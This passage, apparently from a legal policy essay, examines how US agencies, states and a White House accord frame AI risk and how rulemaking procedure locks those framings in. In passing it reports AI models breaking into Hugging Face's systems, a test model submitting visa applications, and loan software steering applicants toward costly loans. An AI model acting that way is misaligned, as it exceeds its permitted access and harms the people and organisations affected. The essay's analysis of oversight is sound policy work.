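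The proposal addresses practical lock-in well, since an agency with other priorities could not put off the analysis indefinitely. But it suits lead unusually well, because the harmful substance stayed the same while scientists learned that smaller amounts were dangerous. The chatbot agency could commit in advance to a lower rate of false answers, but not to a rule about break-ins that nobody had thought of. Limiting the new analysis to costs and benefits might even strengthen cognitive lock-in, because staff would keep returning to the original measure. A later administration could also repeal the commitment through notice and comment.

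**Waivers and sandboxes.** A waiver excuses a company from a requirement, usually on conditions. A sandbox relaxes some rules for a limited time while companies test products under an agency's supervision. Both ease practical lock-in because they take less work than amending the rule. A sandbox may also ease cognitive lock-in, because officials can watch how a product behaves instead of reading answers to their own questions. The lending agency could let a bank skip the refusal-rate test for a year in return for records of its software's conversations with applicants. Staff who read those conversations would have a good chance of noticing that the software was steering people toward expensive loans.

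These arrangements only relax existing duties, so they can't cover a developer that the rule leaves out. Participation is also voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide will probably stay away. Even a willing company may not know what its systems are doing, as OpenAI's late discoveries in 2026 showed.

If the bank's records did reveal steering, the agency would still need a new proposal and comment period to prohibit it at every bank. It would be easier to renew the waiver each year and offer it to other banks on the same terms. The refusal-rate test would then remain in the rule but have little practical effect, and the public would have had no say in what replaced it.

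## Acting without prior notice and comment

The government can also put a framing into effect before the public has commented on it. The APA exempts several kinds of rule from notice and comment, and officials can influence companies without issuing a rule, by suing them or reaching agreements with them. Much of the federal response in 2026 to the most capable AI models took these forms.

| Route | What makes it binding | How fast it can change | Who is heard before it takes effect |
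|---|---|---|---|
| Good cause rule | The force of law | In force at once, but replacing it needs comments or a new good cause | Anyone the agency chooses to consult |
| Interim final rule | The force of law | In force at once, open to revision after comments | Anyone the agency chooses to consult; the public comments later |
| Military and foreign affairs action | The force of law | Days | Mostly security officials, perhaps the company |
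| Guidance | Nothing directly, though ignoring it is risky | As fast as the agency can rewrite it | Anyone the agency invites |
| Enforcement | A court order or settlement, for that company only | Months or years | The agency and the company |
| Voluntary agreement | Reputation, and sometimes the law on deception | As fast as the signers agree | The signers |

### Good cause and interim final rules

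An agency has good cause to skip notice and comment when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Agencies often rely on this exception. *Open Minds and Harmless Errors* (Hickman and Thomson, 2016) cites a Government Accountability Office audit, which found that from 2003 through 2010 agencies published no proposal for 35% of major rules (those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more) and 44% of other rules. Agencies claimed good cause for 77% of the major rules they issued without a proposal.

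Courts read the exception narrowly and often reject agencies' claims to it. After the break-ins of 2026, an AI agency would have a fairly good argument, at least at first, because a malicious software package can run on 15 systems within an hour, long before a 60-day comment period would end. But an agency that first acted in December, almost five months after OpenAI's disclosure, would struggle to explain why it had no time to ask for comments.

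Many agencies compromise by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterward, as the Commerce Department did with its 2025 export rule on AI chips. Hickman and Thomson found that when an agency does this without a valid exception, some courts hold that the later comments don't fix the mistake, while others accept them as a full substitute for earlier ones. If late comments always suffice, agencies have little reason to publish proposals first. Hickman and Thomson suggested that courts presume such rules invalid unless the agency can show, for example, that it responded properly to the comments it received.

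The Supreme Court was more lenient in *Little Sisters* (2020). It refused to ask whether the agencies had kept an open mind, and it held that their interim rules had given the public adequate notice of the final rules. An agency can therefore use an interim rule as its proposal, but the final rule must then probably pass the logical outgrowth test. If the invented chatbot agency had issued its testing rule as an interim rule, it would still need another notice, or a new good cause, to add AI agents.

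### Whether late comments change a rule

By the time people comment on an interim rule, companies have started to comply with it. The reasons Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski gave for why agencies rarely rework a finished proposal should apply even more strongly to a rule already in force.

The GAO figures partly support this. Of 123 major rules issued without a proposal, agencies asked for comments afterward on 77. For 51 of those, they issued a new final rule that responded to the comments, often by making changes. The remaining 72 of the 123 rules (59%) had no later version that took comments into account, although even the newest rules in the audit were nearly two years old when GAO published it.

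So late comments can have an effect when an agency revisits its rule, but agencies often don't, and this practical lock-in is the larger problem. GAO's counts don't distinguish new framings from new details, and they can't be compared with Shapiro's results because he counted requests and GAO counted rules.

### Repealing rules without comment

President Trump tried to use the good cause exception to repeal rules on a large scale. In a memorandum of 9 April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, he told agencies to check their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, *West Virginia* and *Ohio v. EPA*. He directed them to repeal clearly unlawful rules without notice and comment where the exception allowed it. He argued that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal, and that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest.

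Older case law is against this theory. In *Consumer Energy Council v. FERC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit rejected an energy agency's argument that it could revoke a defective rule without comments. The court reasoned that any agency could then avoid the procedure by admitting a defect. The memorandum's defenders can answer that a Supreme Court ruling is better evidence of illegality than an agency's own admission. That answer works when the Court has ruled on a nearly identical rule, but it is much weaker under *West Virginia*, because commenters could usefully dispute whether a particular rule raises a major question.

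The 2026 decisions on the Energy Department's stove regulation and EPA's extension for steel mills did not test this theory, because neither agency had skipped public comment on the ground that an existing rule was illegal.

If courts accepted the theory, an agency could drop an outdated framing in a day. It could not adopt a new one the same way, because finding the old rule unlawful doesn't determine what should replace it.

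### National security powers

The APA also exempts rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function, and Congress has separately exempted export controls from most of the Act. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models. The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so outsiders at first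 had only the company's description of it.

This framing defines the harm as foreign access to a dangerous capability and measures it by the user's nationality. Like other descriptions of AI as a foreign threat, it doesn't fit the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed five weeks later.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the letter covered the models themselves rather than particular outputs, and that the department had previously said potential access to controlled technology does not count as releasing it.

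Commerce ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The restriction lasted 18 days, whereas an agency would need months to repeal an ordinary rule. It may still have helped make staged access a habit. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* describes staged access as "quietly becoming the norm" and cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which, after a government request, the company released only to approved customers.

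### Guidance and enforcement

Guidance tells companies how an agency reads the law or plans to use its powers. The chatbot agency could publish a page saying that it counts any AI agent that talks to customers as a chatbot. If developers complied, the agency would have widened its framing without a proposal. If one refused, the agency would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

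Under *Mortgage Bankers*, an agency can replace an interpretation without taking comments. But it can't ignore its earlier guidance entirely, because a court may check its decisions against that guidance, as the Supreme Court did in the 2025 e-cigarette case.

An investigation can influence companies before an agency has decided anything. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic warned the investigation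 could lead to changes in how the company designs its models.

The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it will probably ask whether a company misled its customers or caused them an injury they could not avoid. Hugging Face fits this framing awkwardly because it was the victim of a break-in, but not obviously a consumer whom OpenAI had deceived. The FTC could argue that a break-in is unfair to the victim's own users, and whether that argument works may depend on what the models took.

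Enforcement orders are slow to correct. FTC orders commonly last 20 years, so one signed in 2027 could still require a company in the 2040s to test for the problems of 2026, unless the commission agreed to modify it. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but other companies' lawyers study the orders for clues about what the commission expects. The public can usually comment on a proposed settlement, but only after the commission and the company have negotiated it.

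### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the document is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because the president calls AI "super intelligence".

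The fullest account of its text is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
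4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved.

The framing covers frontier models, including models still in training, which a rule about released products would miss. Each company is responsible for its own technology. The harms include cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". The test is whether a company's controls are "operating as intended".

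The accord's description of harm is up to date. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and no agency could have completed an ordinary rulemaking in that time. Its list of harms is open-ended but does not name discrimination or loss of privacy, which NTIA emphasized in 2023.

The idea of using audits predates the accord. NTIA built most of its 2023 request around them, and three years later a different administration chose them again, although no rule required it to. This could be cognitive lock-in, but audits may simply be a sensible tool. Large companies also check their financial accounts with internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, so the signers had a familiar model to copy. The model is weaker here because accountants can compare a company's books with shared accounting standards, while an auditor under the accord would mostly compare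 a company's AI controls with the company's own intentions, so a company with modest intentions could pass.

The accord is voluntary. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called it "morally binding" and note that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it calls for. Robin Jia, a computer scientist they interviewed, doubted that the government should put so much faith in self-policing.

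### The task force and its deadlines

A task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

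*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, took charge of building a system for reporting incidents. The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. The task force was thus asking for roughly the same incident reports that the chatbot agency could require only through a full rulemaking, though a company that refuses faces political pressure rather than a legal penalty.

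The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on these, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| By the end of | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring staff |
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
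| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee, which would check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably check. The auditors have no deadline to finish. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House again describes the aim as keeping models from entering systems "in unexpected ways".

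### Whether speed prevents lock-in

Informal action largely avoids legal lock-in. No court will compare the next version of the accord with the last one, and the signers agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. The June 2026 executive order on testing new models also changed quickly. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House called off the original signing in May about three hours before the ceremony, and discusses a 90-day window for government access before release. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows at most 30 days.

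That delay came after David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, telephoned the president to pass on concerns from some in the industry, and no new information about the risk explains it. When officials can revise a framing in days, they can also do it for poor reasons, and nobody has to explain the change in a form that a court can review. Notice and comment gives a hospital or a university a right to be heard, at least formally. The task force may consult outsiders, but the meeting that set the December deadlines was between officials and the six companies. Universities and civil society groups cite sources much more heavily in Tran and colleagues' study, so leaving them out probably means the government gets less evidence.

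Informal framings can also last. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would become licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. According to the accord itself, it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. The Federation of American Scientists describes a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that Congress explicitly kept voluntary in 2014. By 2016, officials had reorganized the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five main functions. They needed no new law or executive order, and the agencies already had the staff to run the audits. The framework fit the existing system, which made the change easy but might also make people slow to replace it. That would be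 a problem only if the framework was mistaken, which this case doesn't show.

Contracts may work the same way for the accord. By January each company should have hired an auditor to examine particular controls, and auditors will build their methods and staff around that work. The accord's public promises may also acquire legal force, because a company that breaks one could be accused of deceiving its customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to keep them consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. That advice is prudent, but it gives companies a reason to keep describing the risk the same way everywhere.

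Lawmakers can still reject the accord's framing. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and WilmerHale expects them to investigate how companies test and monitor their models. If Congress decides to write the four layers into a statute, it could ask for the outside evidence that the White House did not formally collect. By then the companies would have audit contracts and board committees in place, and a strong interest in telling Congress that the system works.

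## Five federal AI rulemakings compared with their first documents

Federal agencies usually publish something before they regulate, so readers can check whether they kept their first description of a risk. The table makes this comparison for five federal efforts on AI. It also includes the Commerce Department's 2025 rule on exporting AI chips, which used the same computing threshold as the department's proposal on large models.

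| Case | First framing | What emerged later | What became of the framing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars (road safety agency, 2020) | Four functions inside the driving system | Cars mishandled construction zones, school buses and emergency scenes | Measure replaced twice, with no driving standard yet | Experience on the road, statute, change of administration |
| Medical software (FDA, 2019) | Software that changes after approval | Some AI gives varying answers without changing | Kept, and written into a 2022 statute | Statute |
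| Commercial surveillance (FTC, 2022) | Companies' collection and use of consumer data | Chatbots reached the public | Dropped without a proposal | Inaction, then change of administration |
| Decision-support software (health department, 2023) | Predictions that clinicians cannot check | Language models entered health records | Narrowed in 2024, with removal proposed in December 2025 | Comments, then change of administration |
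| Reports on large models (Commerce, 2024) | Models above a computing threshold | Models far below the threshold became very capable | Dropped federally, but states copied the threshold | Change of administration |
| AI chip exports (Commerce, January 2025) | Foreign access to chips and trained models | Little, in four months | Dropped | Change of administration |

These five hand-picked cases show some of what can happen to a first framing, but not how often each outcome occurs. The change of president in January 2025 also affected all five efforts, which makes it hard to separate the effects of what agencies learned from the effects of the election.

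Legal lock-in had little chance to affect these rulemakings. Only the health department's proposal became a final rule through notice and comment, and no court decision determined the outcome of any of the five.

The self-driving case and the chip rule are the clearest evidence against the lock-in argument, because the agencies abandoned their first framings without much difficulty. The health department's rule is also evidence against it, since comments changed what the rule covered. The medical software paper and the computing threshold lasted longer, but rulemaking procedure doesn't explain why. The FTC case is weak evidence either way.

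### Self-driving cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator that lost *State Farm*, began by looking inside the machine. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an advance notice, asked how the agency should oversee hardware and software that can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. It divided the job into four functions:

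1. sensing, or taking in information about the surroundings;
2. perception, or working out what is there;
3. planning, or deciding what to do;
4. control, or carrying out the plan.

For example, a car approaching a stopped school bus has to detect the flashing lights, recognize the bus, decide to stop and apply the brakes.

NHTSA was openly unsure of this framing. Like Collingridge, it warned that a premature standard "might focus on the wrong metric" and give people an unreliable sense of security. At the time, 66 companies had permits to test automated cars with safety drivers in California, but nobody in the United States could buy one. The agency asked which aspects of driving it should regulate, and whether to regulate them at all before the cars were in wide commercial use.

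By January 2025, NHTSA had turned to a different measure, the safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Companies in aviation and nuclear energy already write them. *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary program, AV STEP, built around safety cases. An independent assessor would have examined each company's safety case, and NHTSA would then have set conditions for taking part. The agency chose this approach because the data, methods and metrics for a performance standard "do not yet exist". The 2020 notice had discussed an industry standard for safety cases but had focused on the four functions.

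NHTSA withdrew AV STEP in June 2026, citing the comments, its own reevaluation and progress on other projects. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) identifies two of those projects as the agency's April 2025 framework for automated vehicles and a larger exemption program. In the same week, the United States voted for a global regulation whose draft required manufacturers to submit a safety case, so the agency seems to have objected more to the AV STEP program than to the use of safety cases.

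NHTSA now plans to test how automated vehicles behave. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency announced in March that it had begun work on binding performance requirements. According to the agenda quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and objective, repeatable tests for them. The agency planned to publish another advance notice in October 2026, almost six years after the first.

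Experience on the road supports the change. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A car could be able to detect traffic cones, recognize them and brake, yet drive on because its software misjudged what the cones meant for the road ahead. A test of the whole maneuver would catch this without anyone having to identify which function failed.

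NHTSA's idea of harm has widened too. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes, and it received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems from mid-June through December 2025. But self-driving cars have also gotten in the way of emergency crews. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may not hit anything, so the incident could be missing from crash reports.

NHTSA kept the object and responsible party from its 2020 framing but changed the measure twice, so the framing did not bind it. The statute probably explains more of the latest choice than the first notice does. Car safety standards must be practicable and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so manufacturers need tests they can run themselves. A safety case leaves more to an assessor's judgment than such tests do. Politics explains some of the timing, because NHTSA published AV STEP five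 days before President Biden left office.

NHTSA's main problem has been delay. In September 2026 the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency" and blamed the Biden administration for years of inaction (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). This criticism is only partly fair, because NHTSA introduced the crash reports and adapted several crash protection standards to driverless cars during those years. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, notes that the new strategy creates no binding obligations. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends, but Sidley considers it far from clear that he will.

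### The missing driver in older car standards

NHTSA's older standards are better evidence of lock-in than its 2020 notice. Most of them assume a human driver, and the agency is still removing that assumption one standard at a time. The July agenda lists eight rulemakings to adapt ten standards. In 2026 the agency has already proposed to:

- exempt cars without manual controls from having to display the gear position;
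- exempt them from the standards on windshield wiping and defrosting;
- let manufacturers put the tire information label on the left side of a car that has no "driver's side";
- drop the requirement for a brake pedal, in a standard that Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* dates to 1995.

Few people would argue that a driverless car needs mirrors for a driver, and Morrison called this "pretty common sense". But each change to the standards needs its own rulemaking, and NHTSA spent several years on research to find the affected standards. The last volume covers 23 of them. This is practical lock-in, and in this case procedure is clearly part of the cause.

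NHTSA can exempt cars from these standards in the meantime. It used to fix the conditions for an exempted vehicle's whole life. Since June 2025 it has been able to put a permanent duty to accept oversight in the published decision and the detailed conditions in a separate authorization, which it can revise as the cars improve or problems appear. A company might start with slow trips in one neighborhood and later get permission to drive across a city. The authorization is much easier to correct than a rule, but the public may get to comment only on the original application.

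### Medical software that changes after approval

The FDA's first framing lasted longer, even though it began in a document with no legal force. By April 2019 the agency had authorized only "locked" algorithms, according to Hogan Lovells' *An Intelligent Approach for Regulating Medical Device AI* (2019). A manufacturer generally needs the agency's permission again before making a significant change to a device, which would be unworkable for software that kept learning from patients and might change every day.

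FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested reviewing a plan for future changes along with the device. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumors in breast scans and expects to retrain it on images from new scanners. Its plan would describe the retraining and set the tests each new version must pass. If a version passed, the company could release it without another application. Using the software to look for a different disease would normally require a new review.

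The FDA acknowledged that its approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully" (Covington, *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2019). It received more than 100 comments. Commenters mostly urged the agency to work with the groups already developing industry standards and to clarify its expectations, according to JD Supra (2019). The FDA responded in January 2021 with an action plan, which Lenz (2021) describes in *FDA Continues Discussion of AI/ML Software Medical Devices*.

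Congress authorized change-control plans by statute in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance two years later and reissued it in August 2025. The 2019 paper proposed that plans include a description of the expected changes and a protocol for making them safely. The guidance adds an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, and it covers both manual and automatic updates.

The 2019 paper defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. The original distinction did not account for many language models, which do not change with use but can give different results for the same input. A patient could describe the same chest pain twice and get different advice from the same version of a model. A change-control plan covers differences between versions of a product, so it does not address this variation.

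But the FDA had noticed the newer problem. Its digital health advisory committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to medical devices that use generative AI, and the agency can ask for evidence about inconsistent answers when it first reviews a device. The framing therefore survived mainly because it solved a real problem and Congress endorsed it. But if it becomes outdated, the statute will make part of it harder to remove.

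### The FTC's unfinished surveillance rule

The FTC's 2022 advance notice was much broader. It contained 95 questions, and PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* lists children's data, consent, data security and biometrics among the topics. The commission used the term "commercial surveillance" for the business of collecting, analyzing and profiting from information about people. It treated AI mostly as a way of making decisions about consumers and asked about errors and discrimination in those decisions.

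The comment period closed on 21 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days later. The notice's concerns still applied to some uses of chatbots, such as collecting intimate details from conversations. They applied less well to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and hardly at all to an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers.

The FTC never proposed a surveillance rule. The change of administration can't fully explain this, because the previous majority had more than two years after the comments closed. The subscription rule, made under the FTC's special procedure, took just over five years from advance notice to published final rule. At that pace, a surveillance rule would have been published in September 2027. But the FTC's revision of its children's privacy rule also took more than five years under ordinary notice and comment, so the special procedure is not the only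 cause of delay.

The FTC (2026) promised the Senate Commerce Committee in testimony that it would address unlawful conduct involving privacy and data security "while promoting data-driven innovation". If a future commission wanted a rule on AI agents, it would be safer to start with a new advance notice, to avoid the objection Commissioner Holyoak raised about subscriptions.

### Predictions in health records

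The health department completed its rule quickly and changed the rule's scope in response to comments. The department runs a voluntary certification program for health records software. Most large vendors seek certification because hospitals need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments.

In April 2023 the department proposed that this software should show clinicians how its prediction tools work. A doctor who saw a warning that a patient might develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could then look up the data behind the tool and how its developer had tested it for accuracy and fairness. The proposal made the software vendor responsible, and the harm it addressed was clinicians relying on predictions that were wrong or unfair for their patients. The measure was disclosure, with no minimum level of accuracy.

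The proposal would have covered tools that the records software merely enabled or connected with, including other companies' products. The final rule, published in January 2024, applies to tools that the vendor supplies as part of its own product. For these, the vendor must provide 31 pieces of information. If a hospital builds its own sepsis tool, the vendor does not have to explain how it works.

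This change altered both the object of the rule and the extent of the vendor's responsibility, and it took less than nine months. Because it narrowed the proposal, it carried little risk under the logical outgrowth test.

The day before the proposal appeared in the Federal Register, Microsoft and Epic, a large vendor of health records software, announced that they would use OpenAI's language models to draft replies to patients' messages. The final rule covers models that learn from training data and support decisions with a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That includes a language model that recommends a treatment, but one that drafts a reply is harder to classify, even though the reply might contain a medical mistake. The vendor may also be unable to describe the training data of a model it bought from another company.

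In December 2025 the department proposed to remove the AI disclosures, which it called "model cards". The removal was part of a broader proposal subtitled "Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity", so the change of administration is the most likely cause. Having to hold another comment period slowed the repeal, but the department still proposed dropping the framing less than two years after adopting it. The repeal would not give vendors guidance on language models.

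### Reports on large models and limits on chips

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report on them to the Commerce Department, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law. The order used a simple test to identify such models, which was whether their training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold was to apply only until the department defined its own technical conditions.

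A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) the model trains on. A model with one trillion parameters that trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, and it is harder to dispute than a forecast of the model's abilities. The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford that much computing.

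The Commerce Department kept the threshold in its proposed rule of 11 September 2024. The rule would have required developers to report every quarter on their training plans, protection of the finished model and safety test results. The department did raise the order's minimum network speed for a cluster of computers to count, from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

Parts of this framing fit the incidents of 2026 fairly well. The duty to report applied whether or not a model was released to the public, so it could have covered models in internal tests. Biden's order also listed the ability to evade human control among the dangers. Officials had anticipated some of the risk, which weakens the premise that they always learn about risks after the framing is set.

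The measure became outdated much faster. The day after the proposal appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that solves harder problems when it uses more computing power to work out its answer. A threshold based on training does not count that computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek's figures for the model underlying R1, with 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ training operations, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold.

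President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department took its proposed reporting rule no further. The rule was based on a law from 1950 and might have been open to challenge under the major questions doctrine, but it never got far enough for a court to consider that question.

Five days before the revocation, the department had published an interim final rule on exports of AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while most other countries faced limits, generally equivalent to about 50,000 of the leading chips of the time through 2027. The rule also restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best model that anyone could download, so the restriction would have loosened as downloadable models improved, without a new rule each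 time.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comment on the rule and to begin complying with most of it. On 13 May, before the comment period ended, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The APA exemption for export controls let it act this quickly. When the department restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, it named the models instead of using a computing threshold.

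### How the computing threshold spread

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations remains in state law, although every federal attempt to use it has ended. California's legislature put it into a safety bill in 2024, together with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model by the same number of operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶.

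The states had good practical reasons to copy a number that large developers already knew, especially when a different threshold in each state would have made compliance harder, but no rulemaking doctrine required them to. Copying let a temporary federal number become state law without a federal agency having to defend it in a final rule. This looks like practical lock-in, possibly with some cognitive lock-in, outside the federal procedure.

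The threshold could still be a sensible first filter. The worst incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that such laws are meant to reach. SB 53 also counts the computing a developer uses to modify a model after its original training, so a company can't avoid the law just by splitting the work into stages.

The more serious weakness is that a fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing each year for the same level of ability, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. An equally dangerous model could then fall well below the threshold, while larger but harmless models might exceed it.

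The European Union chose a lower threshold, 10²⁵, for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. Developers can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold is subject to those duties, and the European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California's safeguard is weaker because only the legislature can change the threshold, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

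## AI rulemaking in Colorado, California, New York City and the federal courts

States, cities and the federal courts also write binding rules on AI, and the federal APA does not govern any of them. Their rulemaking shows more clearly how a definition changes from draft to draft, because a change of president cut short most of the federal efforts. They all publish a draft and take comments, but they differ in how they handle changes to that draft.

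| Body | How the public takes part | When the draft changes |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Department of Law | Written comments and a hearing | The department must release a revised draft at least five days before the hearing on it |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | At least 45 days of comments | 15 more days if the change is "sufficiently related" to the original, otherwise a new 45-day notice |
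| New York City's consumer and worker protection department | Comments and a hearing, with at least 30 days' notice | In its rulemaking on hiring tools, the department published a second proposal and held a second hearing |
| Federal courts' rules committees | Usually six months of comments | After substantial changes, the committee should publish again unless it decides that more comment would not help |

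California's test resembles the logical outgrowth test. A change is sufficiently related if a reasonable member of the affected public could have seen from the notice that it might result. The main difference is how long a modest change takes. A federal agency that wants to be safe needs a supplemental notice, which can take many months, while a California agency can post the new text for 15 days. But the California agency must finish within a year of its original notice or start again, so a late change that needs a new 45-day notice can make the whole rule miss that deadline.

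### Colorado replaces a law it never used

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems, which it defined as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law would have required companies to assess each system's impact, run a risk management program and report foreseeable risks of discrimination to the attorney general, but the legislature postponed it and it never took effect.

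A work group set up by the governor then proposed a replacement without those three duties, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, the law defines "automated decision-making technology" as technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. This definition follows the work group's almost word for word. Most duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

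The new law also describes the harm differently. It mainly addresses people who lose an opportunity partly because of a system they cannot see or correct. Companies must disclose that they use such a system, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, correct inaccurate data and offer human review.

This was the largest change of framing in Colorado, and the legislature made it before the attorney general had issued any rule. It shows that a legislature can undo a statute's framing within two years. It was a fairly easy case, though, because the state had never enforced the old law and companies had strong reasons to want it gone.

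Colorado's 2024 law let the attorney general choose whether to write rules. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* notes that the new law requires rules by 1 January 2027 and predicts that they will clarify the law's scope rather than change it.

### Two definitions in one proposal

The Colorado Department of Law (2026), the attorney general's office, asked for informal comments in June and said people could raise issues beyond its questions. By 13 July it had received conflicting comments. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, joined two consumer and children's organizations in asking for rules that would close "loopholes in the legislative text". CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), from a trade association of technology companies, used California's narrower definition as the benchmark.

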